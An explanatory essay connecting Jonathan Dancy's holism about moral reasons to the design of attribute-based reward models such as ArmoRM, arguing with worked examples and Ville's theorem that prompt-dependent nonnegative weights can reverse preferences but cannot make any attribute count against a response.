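# Holism of reasons and the limits of reweighting fixed reward attributes

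## Moral reasons, context and reward models

Holism about reasons is the view that whether a fact counts for or against an act depends on the context. A fact that favours an act in one case may count against a similar act in another, or not count at all. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the view's best-known defender, set it out in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) as part of an argument about whether ethics needs principles.

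Holism also bears on the design of reward models, which developers use to help train language models. A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to track how good the response is. Some reward models first score the response on a fixed list of attributes, such as helpfulness, honesty and verbosity, and then add up the scores using weights that depend on the prompt and are never negative. Letting the weights vary seems to accommodate holism, but how far it does so depends on how context can affect a reason.

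### Reasons that count without deciding

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can save the child only by breaking the promise. You should save the child, obviously, but the promise hasn't stopped mattering. It still favours going to the café; the child's life just favours the rescue a good deal more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* attaches illustrative numbers to the case: 100 units for the rescue, 25 for the promise. Dancy's term for a consideration like the promise is a *contributory reason*, a feature that counts for or against an act without settling by itself whether to do it. (Other philosophers say "pro tanto reason" and mean much the same.)

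Tucker's *A Holist Balance Scale* (2022) divides the weight of a contributory reason into polarity (whether it counts for or against the act) and magnitude (how much it counts). A signed number, *c*, can therefore represent what one feature contributes in one context. This number is positive if the feature favours the act, negative if it counts against the act, and zero if it is no reason either way. The promise has a *c* of 25 in favour of going to the café, and it keeps that value even while the fire makes going there wrong.

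Dancy would dislike the arithmetic. He told Marshall in *ethics without principles*, an interview about his work, that reasons have no unit of measurement, and he thinks that people estimate the strength of reasons rather than measure it. He may well be right, but describing what context does to a reason requires only that *c* have a sign and a zero, and that there be some sense in which the same feature can count for more in one context than in another. Anyone who talks of stronger and weaker reasons already accepts these requirements.

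### Atomism and holism

Atomism is the view that a feature which is a reason in one context has the same polarity and weight in every context. On this view, if a promise is a weighty reason to act today, a promise is always a weighty reason to act, no matter who extracted it or how. Dancy compares this to a kitchen scale, on which butter weighs the same whatever else is in the pan. Holism denies atomism and holds that context can change a feature's weight, its polarity, or whether it is a reason at all.

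Philosophers draw the line between atomism and holism in slightly different places, which matters for reward models. Dancy's definition of atomism, which Donnan (2008) reproduces in a handout, requires only that a reason remain a reason and keep its polarity. Harvard University's *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a graduate seminar handout, likewise defines holism by features that reverse polarity or stop being reasons. Tucker and the encyclopedia entry on weighing also count changes in a reason's weight. A system that gives honesty more weight in one context than in another therefore treats honesty holistically on their definition but not on Dancy's, because honesty remains a reason with the same polarity in both contexts.

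Definitions of holism also differ in strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) takes holism to be the claim that any consideration that is a reason in one case could behave differently in another. This is compatible with some reasons never actually changing. If holism is only the denial of atomism, a single feature that behaves differently in two contexts is enough to establish it. That feature also raises a problem for anyone who scores it the same way everywhere.

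Most of the evidence for even the weaker claim consists of pairs of cases in which the same feature appears in two settings and intuitively counts differently in each. Chappell (2005), in a review of *Ethics without Principles*, remarked that it is hard to discuss such pairs without going through many of them and hoping that readers share the intuitions. Readers often do not share them. Tucker, himself a holist, reports that even holists now reject many of the early cases.

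Dancy also has a more general argument, which starts with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same experience is a reason to believe it isn't. Dancy thinks that everyone accepts holism about reasons for belief, and that it would be very odd if moral reasons followed a different logic. The Harvard handout questions the claim about belief. An epistemologist can reply that how things look was never the basic reason for the belief, or that the experience still favours "red" and knowledge of the drug outweighs it.

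The argument that now persuades the most people concerns partiality. Suppose you can save either your own child or two other children. Most people think that you may save your own child, and many think that you must. Holists explain this by saying that being her parent makes her wellbeing count for more when you are the one deciding. An atomist can answer that parenthood is a second reason, which you add to the reason that her life gives you. Tucker tests the two explanations on a husband who must choose between saving his wife and saving two strangers. If the marriage were a separate reason, a husband with exactly the right motives would have two aims, to save his wife and to save his marriage. He might then sensibly think that he ought to rescue the strangers if his wife's life were at stake but his marriage were not, which is a very implausible account of how a loving husband thinks.

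This appeal to intuition is fairly convincing, though Tucker concedes that a full defence would have to consider more than two hypotheses. But it supports only the claim that a reason's weight can change. To show that a reason can also change direction, holists have to return to the more disputed cases.

*Correction: the first sentence of the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "Tucker's test is fairly convincing as far as it goes, though he concedes that a full defence would have to consider more than two hypotheses."*

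### What context can do to a reason

Philosophers distinguish five effects that adding a condition to an ordinary context can have on what a feature contributes. Each can be defined by the change in *c* alone.

| Role of the condition | What happens to *c* | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | keeps its sign and grows in size | 10 becomes 20 |
| Attenuator | keeps its sign and shrinks, but not to zero | 10 becomes 5 |
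| Disabler | becomes zero | 10 becomes 0 |
| Enabler | becomes nonzero | 0 becomes 10 |
| Reverser | changes sign | 10 becomes −10 |

Dancy says "intensifier" for an amplifier, and the Harvard handout suggests "flipper" for a condition that reverses a reason.

Dancy illustrates amplifying and attenuating with the example of a person in need. The fact that someone needs help is a reason to help them. That reason is stronger if you are the only one who can help, and weaker if the trouble is their own fault. Neither of these further facts has to be a reason in its own right. For example, being the only person around gives you no reason to act unless someone needs help.

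The standard case of disabling is a promise extracted by threats. Having promised to do something is ordinarily a reason to do it, but on Dancy's view a coerced promise gives you no reason at all. The promise to meet your friend at the café is different because the fire only outweighs it. If the fire went out, you would have to keep your appointment. Removing the competing reasons would still leave you with no reason to keep a coerced promise. Dancy has a similar case about a borrowed book, which you normally have reason to return to the lender, but not if the lender stole it from the library.

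Enabling conditions are harder to notice because they usually hold and nobody mentions them. The encyclopedia entry on weighing gives sentience as a possible example. The fact that an act would benefit a beaver is a reason to do it, but the fact that it would benefit a bacterium isn't, perhaps because only the beaver can feel anything. Sentience would then make the beaver's wellbeing count as a reason without being a further reason itself. Dancy compares enabling conditions to the backstage staff in a theatre, who make it possible for the actors to perform but do not appear in the play. Hooker (2013), in his *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Dancy, lists among Dancy's main contributions the idea that the conditions that enable, disable, intensify or attenuate a reason are not part of its content.

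The most dramatic effect of context is to reverse a reason. If someone enjoys an activity, that is normally a reason to help them do it. Dancy holds that if they enjoy humiliating people, their enjoyment is a reason *not* to help, though some holists doubt that this is a real reversal. In the interview with Marshall, he gives an example from detective fiction. The police find the gun in the butler's cupboard, which is a reason to think he is guilty. But if somebody seems to have meant them to find it there, the same discovery is a reason to think he is innocent.

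Calling a context "disabling" or "enabling" assumes that a feature has a normal contribution, which the context changes. Tucker calls this normal contribution the feature's default weight, and its weight in a particular setting its embedded weight. Without a default, we could equally say that coercion disables a promise or that freedom enables it. The only difference in *c* is that it is nonzero in one context and zero in the other, so the label depends on which context we start from. The same is true of amplifying and attenuating. The five roles therefore involve three kinds of change: in size, between zero and nonzero, and in sign.

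Whether a feature of an act counts as a reason, and how strongly, can depend on the act's other features as well as on the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on particularism gives the example of a funny remark. An unduly sombre mood can amplify the humour as a reason for making the remark, and an appreciative audience can enable it. Both are features of the situation. But offensiveness can disable the humour as a reason, and that is a feature of the remark itself. Knowing the situation is therefore not enough to tell whether the humour counts as a reason.

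Holism does not by itself entail particularism, the claim that no finite set of principles governs these changes, because enablers, disablers and the rest might follow rules that somebody could write down. Dancy once argued directly from holism to particularism, but he told Marshall that Michael Ridge and Sean McKeever had persuaded him that the inference fails.

### Adding up reasons that shift

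Tucker argues that a method can score considerations one by one and add the results even if holism is true, provided that context first fixes what each reason weighs in the case at hand. This is a reply to the worry that addition is too regular to capture how reasons combine, which Dancy thinks they do in "peculiar and irregular ways". Physical weight also depends on context and can still be added. Three children weigh less in space than at home, but in either place their combined weight is the sum of their individual weights there.

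He applies the reply to a case where addition seems to fail. An act that benefits only Bert has 10 units of weight in its favour, as does an act that benefits only Ernie, but an act that benefits both has 18 rather than 20. A holist can say that each benefit attenuates the other, so that each contributes 9 when both are present, for a total of 18. This is a little too convenient, because a holist who may adjust the weights after seeing the total can make almost any case fit addition. Still, it shows that addition and holism are consistent. The drawback is that the weight of the benefit to Bert now depends on whether the same act benefits Ernie.

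Tucker also requires the sum to count everything exactly once. The fact that a shot would cause pain is a reason not to fire, and so is the fact that it would cause severe pain, but adding the two in full would count some of the pain twice. Scoring a response for both "helpfulness" and "correctness" raises the same problem, since correctness is much of what makes an answer helpful.

### What a reward model is

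A reward model estimates how a human would judge a language model's responses. Developers need such a measure to train the language model to give better responses, but nobody knows how to write one as a formula. People are much better at comparing responses, so the developer shows annotators a prompt *x* with two responses, *A* and *B*, asks which is better, and collects many such choices. The reward model is a neural network, often a language model with a new final layer, that outputs a number *r*(*x*, *y*) for a response *y* to the prompt *x*. Training adjusts the network until its numbers predict the annotators' choices.

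The usual link between the numbers and the choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers *A* to *B*. It is 50% if the two rewards are equal, about 73% if *A*'s reward is higher by 1, and about 95% if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison therefore raises the reward of the chosen response relative to the other, and raises it more the less probable the formula had made that choice.

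The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction, so a reward of zero has no special meaning. Whether a feature counts for or against a response therefore depends on whether more of it raises or lowers the reward.

The data are also limited, because annotators choose between whole responses and, in the basic procedure, do not record which features moved them. Even if their choices are correct, they don't show which features counted as reasons, just as the verdict that you should save the child doesn't show whether the promise was still a reason.

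In the plainest design the network outputs *r* directly, and it is hard to tell what earned a response its reward. An attribute-based reward model splits the job up. Separate parts of the network, called attribute heads, each score the response on one named attribute, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

$$r(x,y) = w_1(x)\,s_1(x,y) + \dots + w_k(x)\,s_k(x,y), \qquad w_i(x) \ge 0$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the score on attribute *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight on that attribute, which a further network, the gate, computes from the prompt. The attraction is that a developer can look up whether a response won on honesty or merely on length. When two responses to the same prompt compete, attribute *i* contributes

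$$w_i(x)\,\bigl[s_i(x,A) - s_i(x,B)\bigr]$$

to the lead of *A* over *B*. This is the reward model's counterpart of *c*: a signed amount that one feature adds, in one context, to the case for one option over another. The design also follows Tucker's order of operations, with context setting the weights before the addition starts.

### Two requests for jokes

Suppose someone asks a language model for jokes about a colleague to use in a speech at a friendly birthday party, where the colleague will laugh along. Being funny is plainly a reason in favour of a response. Now suppose someone makes the same request but says they want to humiliate the colleague in front of the whole office. Funnier jokes would do more damage, and it is at least plausible that being funny now counts *against* a response, much as a bully's enjoyment counts against helping him.

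Suppose each request has two candidate responses, a set of sharp, funny jokes at the colleague's expense and a polite reply that offers to write something kinder. The jokes are the better response to the request for a friendly speech, and the polite reply is better when the speech is meant to be cruel. This is a preference reversal, a change in which response is better overall. Humour may also have undergone a polarity reversal, in which a feature goes from counting for a response to counting against it. But humour might still favour the jokes and be outweighed by concern for the colleague, as the child's life outweighs the promise. Or the cruel purpose might disable the humour, so that it counts for nothing. An annotator's preference for the polite reply fits all three possibilities, so it does not show which one holds.

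The gate takes the whole prompt as input, including the stated purpose, so it can give humour one weight for the friendly speech and another for the cruel one, but neither weight can be negative. Which of the five effects (amplifying, attenuating, disabling, enabling and reversing) can prompt-dependent nonnegative weights reproduce?

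## How a gating network weights attribute scores by prompt

The design comes from ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which researchers at the University of Illinois and the University of Wisconsin released in May 2024. Earlier reward models with several attributes usually combined the scores in the same way for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, considered this too rigid. They wanted safety to weigh heavily when a prompt could easily draw out an unsafe response, but hardly at all when it asked for help with mathematics, where helpfulness should decide.

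An example with invented numbers shows why one set of weights may not do both jobs. It has only two attributes, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a poison? | Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| How do I make a poison? | Refusal | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Prove this theorem | Correct proof | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prove this theorem | Vague sketch | 0.6 | 0.9 |

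The proof's mediocre safety score is noise, because the safety head was trained on little mathematics. The refusal outscores the poison recipe only if the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the safety weight is below 1.14, and the proof outscores the sketch only if that ratio is above 1.5. No fixed pair of weights satisfies both conditions. A gate could weight helpfulness at 0.2 and safety at 0.8 on the poison prompt, where the refusal would win by 0.76 to 0.26. On the theorem prompt, it could weight helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1, and the proof would win by 0.78 to 0.63.

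### From a response to 19 scores

ArmoRM's backbone is Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta with about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The backbone processes text from left to right in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers that encodes the text so far. ArmoRM runs the prompt and then the response through the backbone and keeps only the hidden state at the very last token, *h*(*x*, *y*). A linear layer turns this into 19 attribute scores:

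$$s_i(x,y) = v_i \cdot h(x,y), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 19$$

An attribute head is therefore just a list of 4,096 numbers, *v*ᵢ. The model computes each score by multiplying each entry of *h* by the matching entry of *v*ᵢ and adding the products.

Wang and colleagues took the 19 attributes from eight existing datasets, in which people or language models had rated single responses on a scale. They preferred such ratings to pairwise choices because a choice doesn't distinguish a pair rated 1 and 5 from a pair rated 2 and 3. Two hundred annotators in the United States had rated the HelpSteer dataset for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness (again) and overall quality. BeaverTails supplied a yes-or-no label for safety, and a dataset of programming answers supplied five attributes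 of code, such as style and readability. Three more datasets each supplied one general quality score, and a small mathematics dataset reused UltraFeedback's instruction-following scale. The researchers rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and fitted the heads by regression, choosing each *v*ᵢ to minimize the squared errors in the predicted ratings.

Near-duplicate attributes, such as the two for helpfulness, were deliberately kept because different judges had applied different rubrics. This conflicts with Tucker's requirement that a sum count everything exactly once. The gate can in principle compensate by splitting the weight between the duplicates, but nothing in the design makes it do so.

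No response had ratings for all 19 attributes, so the regression skipped the missing ratings. The safety head was therefore trained only on BeaverTails, and the code-readability head only on code. Both heads still score every response, including a sonnet, so the reward will be sensible only if the gate gives irrelevant scores little weight.

### From a prompt to 19 weights

The gate's only input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which includes any earlier turns of the conversation. The backbone already computes this state when it processes the prompt and response, so obtaining it takes no extra computation. Because the backbone processes text from left to right, the state holds no information about the response.

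The gate itself is a small network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, or about six million parameters. It produces 19 numbers *z*ᵢ(*x*), which can be positive or negative, and a softmax converts them into weights:

$$w_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{e^{z_1(x)} + \dots + e^{z_{19}(x)}}$$

For three attributes with outputs of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax weights are always positive and add up to one, so an attribute can gain weight only if others lose it. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, after a correction for verbosity. Wang and colleagues call this a mixture of experts, the usual name for a network in which a gate sets how much each component contributes. Here each "expert" is a single attribute score.

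### The order of training

The backbone came from FsfairX, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model that an overlapping group of researchers had already trained. In their blog post announcing ArmoRM, Wang and colleagues explain that they froze the whole backbone and trained only the new linear layer. This takes little compute, since the hidden states never change and the regression can run on a CPU. But the heads can only pick out information that a model trained on overall preferences had already encoded. If predicting those preferences didn't require FsfairX to distinguish honesty from truthfulness, for example, the heads would struggle to recover the difference.

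Next they froze the heads too and trained the gate on about a million pairwise choices from ten datasets. They used the Bradley-Terry formula, but first multiplied the difference between the two rewards by a scale, β. They needed β because averaging ratings between 0 and 1 with weights that add up to one gives rewards that lie close together. If *A* leads by 0.05, the formula gives it a 51% chance of winning without β and over 99% with β at 100. They started β at 100 and trained it along with the gate, but it does not vary by prompt.

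Nobody told the gate which attributes matter for which prompts. If it learned to weight safety heavily on risky prompts, it did so because that helped to predict the annotators' choices. A high weight therefore shows that a score was useful for prediction, and it is only indirect evidence that the attribute gave annotators a reason. The model's download page contains a nice illustration. Wang and colleagues, in *ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1*, print the three largest coefficients for a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest, at 0.199, belongs to code complexity, while instruction following gets 0.079. Perhaps the code-complexity head happens to respond to something useful in lists of words. But anyone who took the label at face value would conclude that the complexity of the code is what matters most in a list of synonyms. (It is only one prompt, and the researchers chose it to demonstrate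 the software.)

The attributes are "fixed" only in the sense that the list of attributes and the parameters of each head stay the same after the regression, whatever the gate does. The scores still depend on the prompt, because the backbone processes the prompt and the response together. The answer "Paris" should get a high correctness score if the prompt asks for the capital of France and a low one if it asks for the capital of Italy. Context can therefore affect ArmoRM's reward through the scores as well as the weights, although only the gate was designed to adjust the reward to context.

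### Correcting for verbosity

Most of the attribute scores turned out to be strongly correlated with the verbosity score. Wang and colleagues point out that nonnegative weights would pass this bias on to the final reward. To see why, write *v* for the verbosity score and hold the weights constant, as they are for any one prompt. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i s_i,\; v\Bigr) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_i, v)$$

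where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. If every covariance on the right is positive and no weight is negative, the reward must rise with verbosity as well. The gate could escape only by moving its weight to the few attributes that don't share the bias, whether or not those are the attributes that matter for the prompt.

Their remedy leaves the gate alone and changes the scores. From each score they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score:

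$$s_i'(x,y) = s_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\,v(x,y)$$

Wang and colleagues choose λᵢ so that the corrected score has no Spearman correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. Spearman's correlation compares rankings instead of raw values, so there is no simple formula for λᵢ. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λᵢ would be the covariance of *s*ᵢ and *v* divided by the variance of *v*. If the covariance were 0.02 and the variance 0.04, λᵢ would be 0.5, and a response that scored 0.2 higher on verbosity than another would need an extra 0.1 on attribute *i* to get the same corrected score.

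The λᵢ do not depend on the prompt. They remove the association with verbosity only on average over one dataset, and a user who asks for an exhaustive report may well want the length that the correction penalises. The subtraction can also give verbosity a negative coefficient in the final reward, although the gate cannot output negative weights.

### How much the gate adds

Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. A reward model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the better response the higher reward, averaged over several categories. ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for FsfairX, the source of its backbone, and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. That was an excellent result for a small model in mid-2024, but it is now dated. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse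 Autoencoder* (2025) reports scores on the successor benchmark, RewardBench 2, of 66.5 for ArmoRM and 71.8 for another open model of the same size.

The 5.4-point lead over FsfairX doesn't show how much the gate contributes, because ArmoRM also had the attribute ratings, the verbosity correction and a million pairwise choices for training its gate. The paper's first version, from June 2024, included no comparison that would separate these factors. Wang and colleagues added one for the version published that November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They replaced the gate with 19 learned weights, the same for every prompt, and kept the heads, the correction and the training setup unchanged.

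| Category | FsfairX (Bradley-Terry) | ArmoRM, fixed weights | ArmoRM, gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Prior sets | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |

("Prior sets" are older test collections, which count half as much as the other categories.)

So 4.1 of the 5.4 points came with the gate. The improvement is mostly in Chat Hard, where the fixed weights had done worse than FsfairX, and in Reasoning. Safety had been the main argument for varying the weights, but it gained only 2 points, and the easy Chat category lost 2.5.

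This is decent evidence that weights should depend on the prompt, though it comes from one benchmark, and the gate has about six million adjustable parameters, compared with 19 for the alternative. It provides little evidence about how the weights need to vary. The whole 4.1-point gain might have come from making some attributes matter more and others less, which is the kind of context-dependence that Dancy's definition of atomism already allows.

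### Looking inside a gated model

Varying the weights makes a reward model's internal computation harder to study. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for tracing how reward models compute their outputs. An ordinary reward model multiplies the final hidden state by a single list of numbers, which Nadaf calls the reward direction. Multiplying hidden states from earlier layers by this same direction shows roughly where in the network the preference for one response over another forms.

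ArmoRM has 19 such directions, and the gate mixes them differently for every prompt. The library uses their plain average to analyze the model as a whole and provides each direction separately for analyzing particular attributes. Nadaf leaves the gate out because presenting any single direction as representative of every prompt would be misleading.

For any one prompt, the reward has an exact direction in the final hidden state, although no single direction is exact for every prompt. Both responses to a prompt receive the same attribute weights, so the reward for that prompt is a fixed linear function of the final hidden state. One could compute its direction from the gate's output and the verbosity correction. The plain average instead gives every attribute a weight of 1/19 on every prompt and omits the correction.

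The gate cannot explain a difference Nadaf found between ArmoRM and Skywork, a reward model with a single direction. Using about 695 RewardBench pairs, he measured how deep in the network the gap between two responses reaches half its final size. In Skywork, this happened about 90% of the way through on average, with little variation between pairs. In ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 64% to 78% depending on the category, and individual pairs varied much more. Nadaf attributes the difference to ArmoRM's multi-attribute, gated design, but his measurement leaves out the gate. The gate cannot have changed the hidden states either, because the backbone was frozen before the gate existed. The difference may come from averaging the 19 heads or from the backbone itself.

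### Gates and weights since ArmoRM

Later systems have mostly kept ArmoRM's convention of nonnegative weights that add up to one, while changing where the weights come from or what they combine. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025), a prompt-aware method for training language models on several objectives, follows this convention. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) does too, but its weights don't depend on the prompt. The user sets them, for instance to ask for more safety and less helpfulness. The reward model uses the weights to blend descriptions of the objectives rather than to add up finished scores. It then uses the blend to adjust its internal features before scoring a response token by token.

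*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) also uses a context-dependent gate whose nonnegative weights sum to one. These weights mix the parameters of several expert language models rather than attribute scores, so the gate changes the model that generates the responses. The mixture can differ at each layer, which allows some combinations of behaviour that a single mixture for all layers would rule out.

The work most similar to ArmoRM is *Pragma-VL* (2026), which deals with models that handle images as well as text. Its reward model balances helpfulness against safety according to the query, and outputs both the separate scores and a weighted total. ArmoRM's heads were fully trained before its gate, whereas *Pragma-VL* trains its heads jointly with one another and with the weighted total, and reports better accuracy than when the heads are trained first. Joint training may make the heads harder to interpret,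 since a head that also has to help predict the overall preference may measure the attribute it is named after less closely.

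## What nonnegative weights can and cannot express

ArmoRM's benchmark results suggest that varying the weights by prompt is useful, but the formula for the reward determines which effects the weights can produce, regardless of how the gate is trained.

### Dominance

Suppose that response *A* scores at least as high as response *B* on every attribute. The lead of *A* over *B* is

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \sum_i w_i(x)\,\bigl[s_i(x,A) - s_i(x,B)\bigr]$$

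Every weight and every bracket is nonnegative, so every term in the sum is too. *A* therefore gets at least as high a reward as *B*, whatever the prompt. If *A* also scores higher than *B* on at least one attribute, *A* dominates *B*. The two rewards can still be equal in that case, if every attribute on which *A* scores higher has zero weight. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a model like ArmoRM always gives the dominant response a strictly higher reward.

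If the score on attribute *i* rises by δ and the other scores stay the same, the reward changes by *w*ᵢ(*x*)δ, which is never negative. A higher score can count for a response or make no difference, but it can't count against one. Of the five roles a condition can play, nonnegative weights therefore can't express the reverser. A larger gate or more training data would not help, because the restriction comes from the sign of the weights.

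With nonnegative weights, raising one score never lowers the reward if the other scores stay the same. A feature of the text can still lower the reward by lowering one of the scores. For example, making a reply funnier may also make it more hurtful, and the reward may then fall because the safety score has fallen.

Restricting the gate to nonnegative weights limits the damage from labelling errors. A gate that could output negative weights might learn from a few mislabelled comparisons to penalise honesty on some kinds of prompt, whereas with nonnegative weights it could at worst ignore honesty.

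In ArmoRM, the result holds for the scores after the verbosity correction, because those are the scores the weights multiply. Suppose two responses have raw helpfulness scores of 0.80 and 0.75 and verbosity scores of 0.9 and 0.3. If the correction subtracts half the verbosity score, their corrected helpfulness scores are 0.35 and 0.60. The first response scores higher on both raw attributes but lower on corrected helpfulness. Anyone who checked for dominance in the raw scores would therefore find apparent exceptions caused by the correction.

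### Reversing a preference without reversing an attribute

The two requests for jokes about a colleague show how much the gate can still do. Suppose a reward model has three attributes: enjoyment (how much an audience would enjoy the response), accuracy and harm avoidance. The candidate responses are the sharp jokes, the polite reply, and a set of unfunny jokes that are just as hurtful as the sharp ones.

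| Response | Enjoyment | Accuracy | Harm avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp jokes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Polite reply | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Flat jokes | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A real harm-avoidance head would probably give the sharp jokes a better score when the colleague is going to laugh along. Keeping the scores the same for both requests isolates what the weights do. Let the weights on the three attributes be (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for the friendly speech and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for the humiliating one. The rewards are then:

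| Request | Sharp jokes | Polite reply | Flat jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly speech | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Humiliation | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

The sharp jokes beat the polite reply by 0.26 in the friendly case and lose to it by 0.34 in the cruel one, so the preference reverses. No attribute reverses polarity, however. The sharp and flat jokes differ only in enjoyment, and the sharp ones win by 0.42 in the friendly case and by 0.14 in the cruel one. Enjoyment therefore counts in favour in both cases, though only a third as much in the cruel one.

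The difference matters when someone uses the reward to choose among bad responses. Suppose a language model answers the cruel request with ten sets of jokes that all score 0.1 on harm avoidance and are equally accurate. The reward model will rank the funniest highest. If being funny makes such jokes worse, as it plausibly does, this ranking is backwards, even though the reward model correctly scores the polite reply above all ten.

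Even if the harm-avoidance head should give the sharp jokes a lower score, that could not cancel their lead on enjoyment with these weights. They would have to score more than 0.23 below the flat jokes on harm avoidance. The flat jokes score 0.1, so the sharp jokes would need a score below −0.13, and the scale starts at 0. Whether a lower score would explain the reversal away is a separate question.

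Even the preference reversal depends on having the right attributes. Without harm avoidance, the sharp jokes score (0.9, 0.5) and the polite reply scores (0.2, 0.5), so the sharp jokes dominate. With nonnegative weights, the polite reply can at most tie, and only if all the weight is on accuracy. Softmax rules out that tie because its weights are all positive. Even if the gate detected the cruel purpose perfectly, no nonnegative weights would give the polite reply the higher reward.

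Preference reversals of this kind are common outside ethics. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, asked 647 people to choose among online sellers who offered the same product but differed in price and reputation. In one market, 45% chose a particular seller and 40% chose a rival. In a market with different competitors, the same two sellers got 25% and 53%. This reversal could have happened without anyone deciding that a good reputation was now a drawback. Li and Zhao model such changes partly with nonnegative weights that depend on the market, but they also add a separate term for comparisons between sellers, which can be positive or negative.

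"Context" in their study means the other options on offer. ArmoRM cannot reproduce this effect because its reward for a response depends only on the prompt and that response, so adding a third candidate never changes the order of the other two.

### When one set of weights can satisfy every comparison

Dominance concerns one pair of responses at a time, but a prompt may have several comparisons, and all of them have to share the same weights. The comparisons form a matrix *D* with one row per comparison and one column per attribute. Each entry is the preferred response's score on that attribute minus the rejected response's. Weights *w* agree with every comparison if every entry of *Dw* is positive.

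A theorem of the French mathematician Jean Ville says exactly when such weights exist. In the form given by Border (2020), in *Inequalities and alternatives*, a set of lecture notes, exactly one of these statements is true:

$$\text{there is a } w \ge 0 \text{ with } Dw > 0 \text{ in every row}$$

$$\text{there is a } p \ge 0,\ p \ne 0, \text{ with } p^{\top}D \le 0 \text{ in every column}$$

The vector *p* gives each comparison a nonnegative multiplier. If some choice of *p* makes the sum of the multiplied rows show no advantage for the preferred responses on any attribute, then no nonnegative weights satisfy all the comparisons. Otherwise, suitable weights exist. With only one comparison, suitable weights fail to exist exactly when the preferred response scores no higher than the other on any attribute. This is the dominance result again, along with the trivial case of identical scores.

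With more comparisons, the condition can fail although no response dominates another. Suppose someone asks for jokes about a colleague without giving a purpose, and one candidate is some gentle teasing that scores (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). An annotator prefers it both to the sharp jokes and to the polite reply, which seems very reasonable. The matrix is:

| Comparison | Enjoyment | Accuracy | Harm avoidance |
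|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle teasing minus sharp jokes | −0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gentle teasing minus polite reply | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | −0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Nonnegative weights can satisfy either preference alone, but not both. The teasing beats the sharp jokes if the ratio of the enjoyment weight to the harm-avoidance weight is below 0.75, and it beats the polite reply if that ratio is above 1.67. The bottom row of the table has no positive entry, which is enough to show the conflict without solving for the ratios.

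Dividing the sum by two gives the average of the sharp jokes and the polite reply, (0.55, 0.5, 0.5), which is at least as good as the teasing on every attribute. In general, some nonnegative weights put a response strictly first if and only if no weighted average of its rivals scores at least as high on every attribute. Weighted sums are therefore bad at choosing compromises. They can put the funny extreme or the harmless extreme first, but they can put a middling response strictly first only if it beats each mixture of the two on at least one attribute.

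The annotator in this example hasn't reversed the polarity of any attribute. The teasing beats the sharp jokes because it is less harmful, and it beats the polite reply because it is more enjoyable. Perhaps the annotator minds severe harm a great deal and mild harm very little. If the harm-avoidance head had given the teasing 0.7 instead of 0.4, the three responses would keep their order on that attribute, and equal weights on enjoyment and harm avoidance would put the teasing first. No rescaling that preserves the order on each attribute can explain a preference for a dominated response, because the dominant response stays ahead on every attribute. A preference for a dominated response is therefore much better evidence of a polarity reversal (or of a missing attribute) than a set of comparisons that merely fails Ville's condition.

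The two statements in the theorem can't both be true. Suppose *w* and *p* both exist. Then *p*ᵀ*Dw* must be positive, because every entry of *Dw* is positive and *p* has at least one positive entry and no negative ones. But it must also be zero or negative, because no entry of *p*ᵀ*D* is positive and no entry of *w* is negative.

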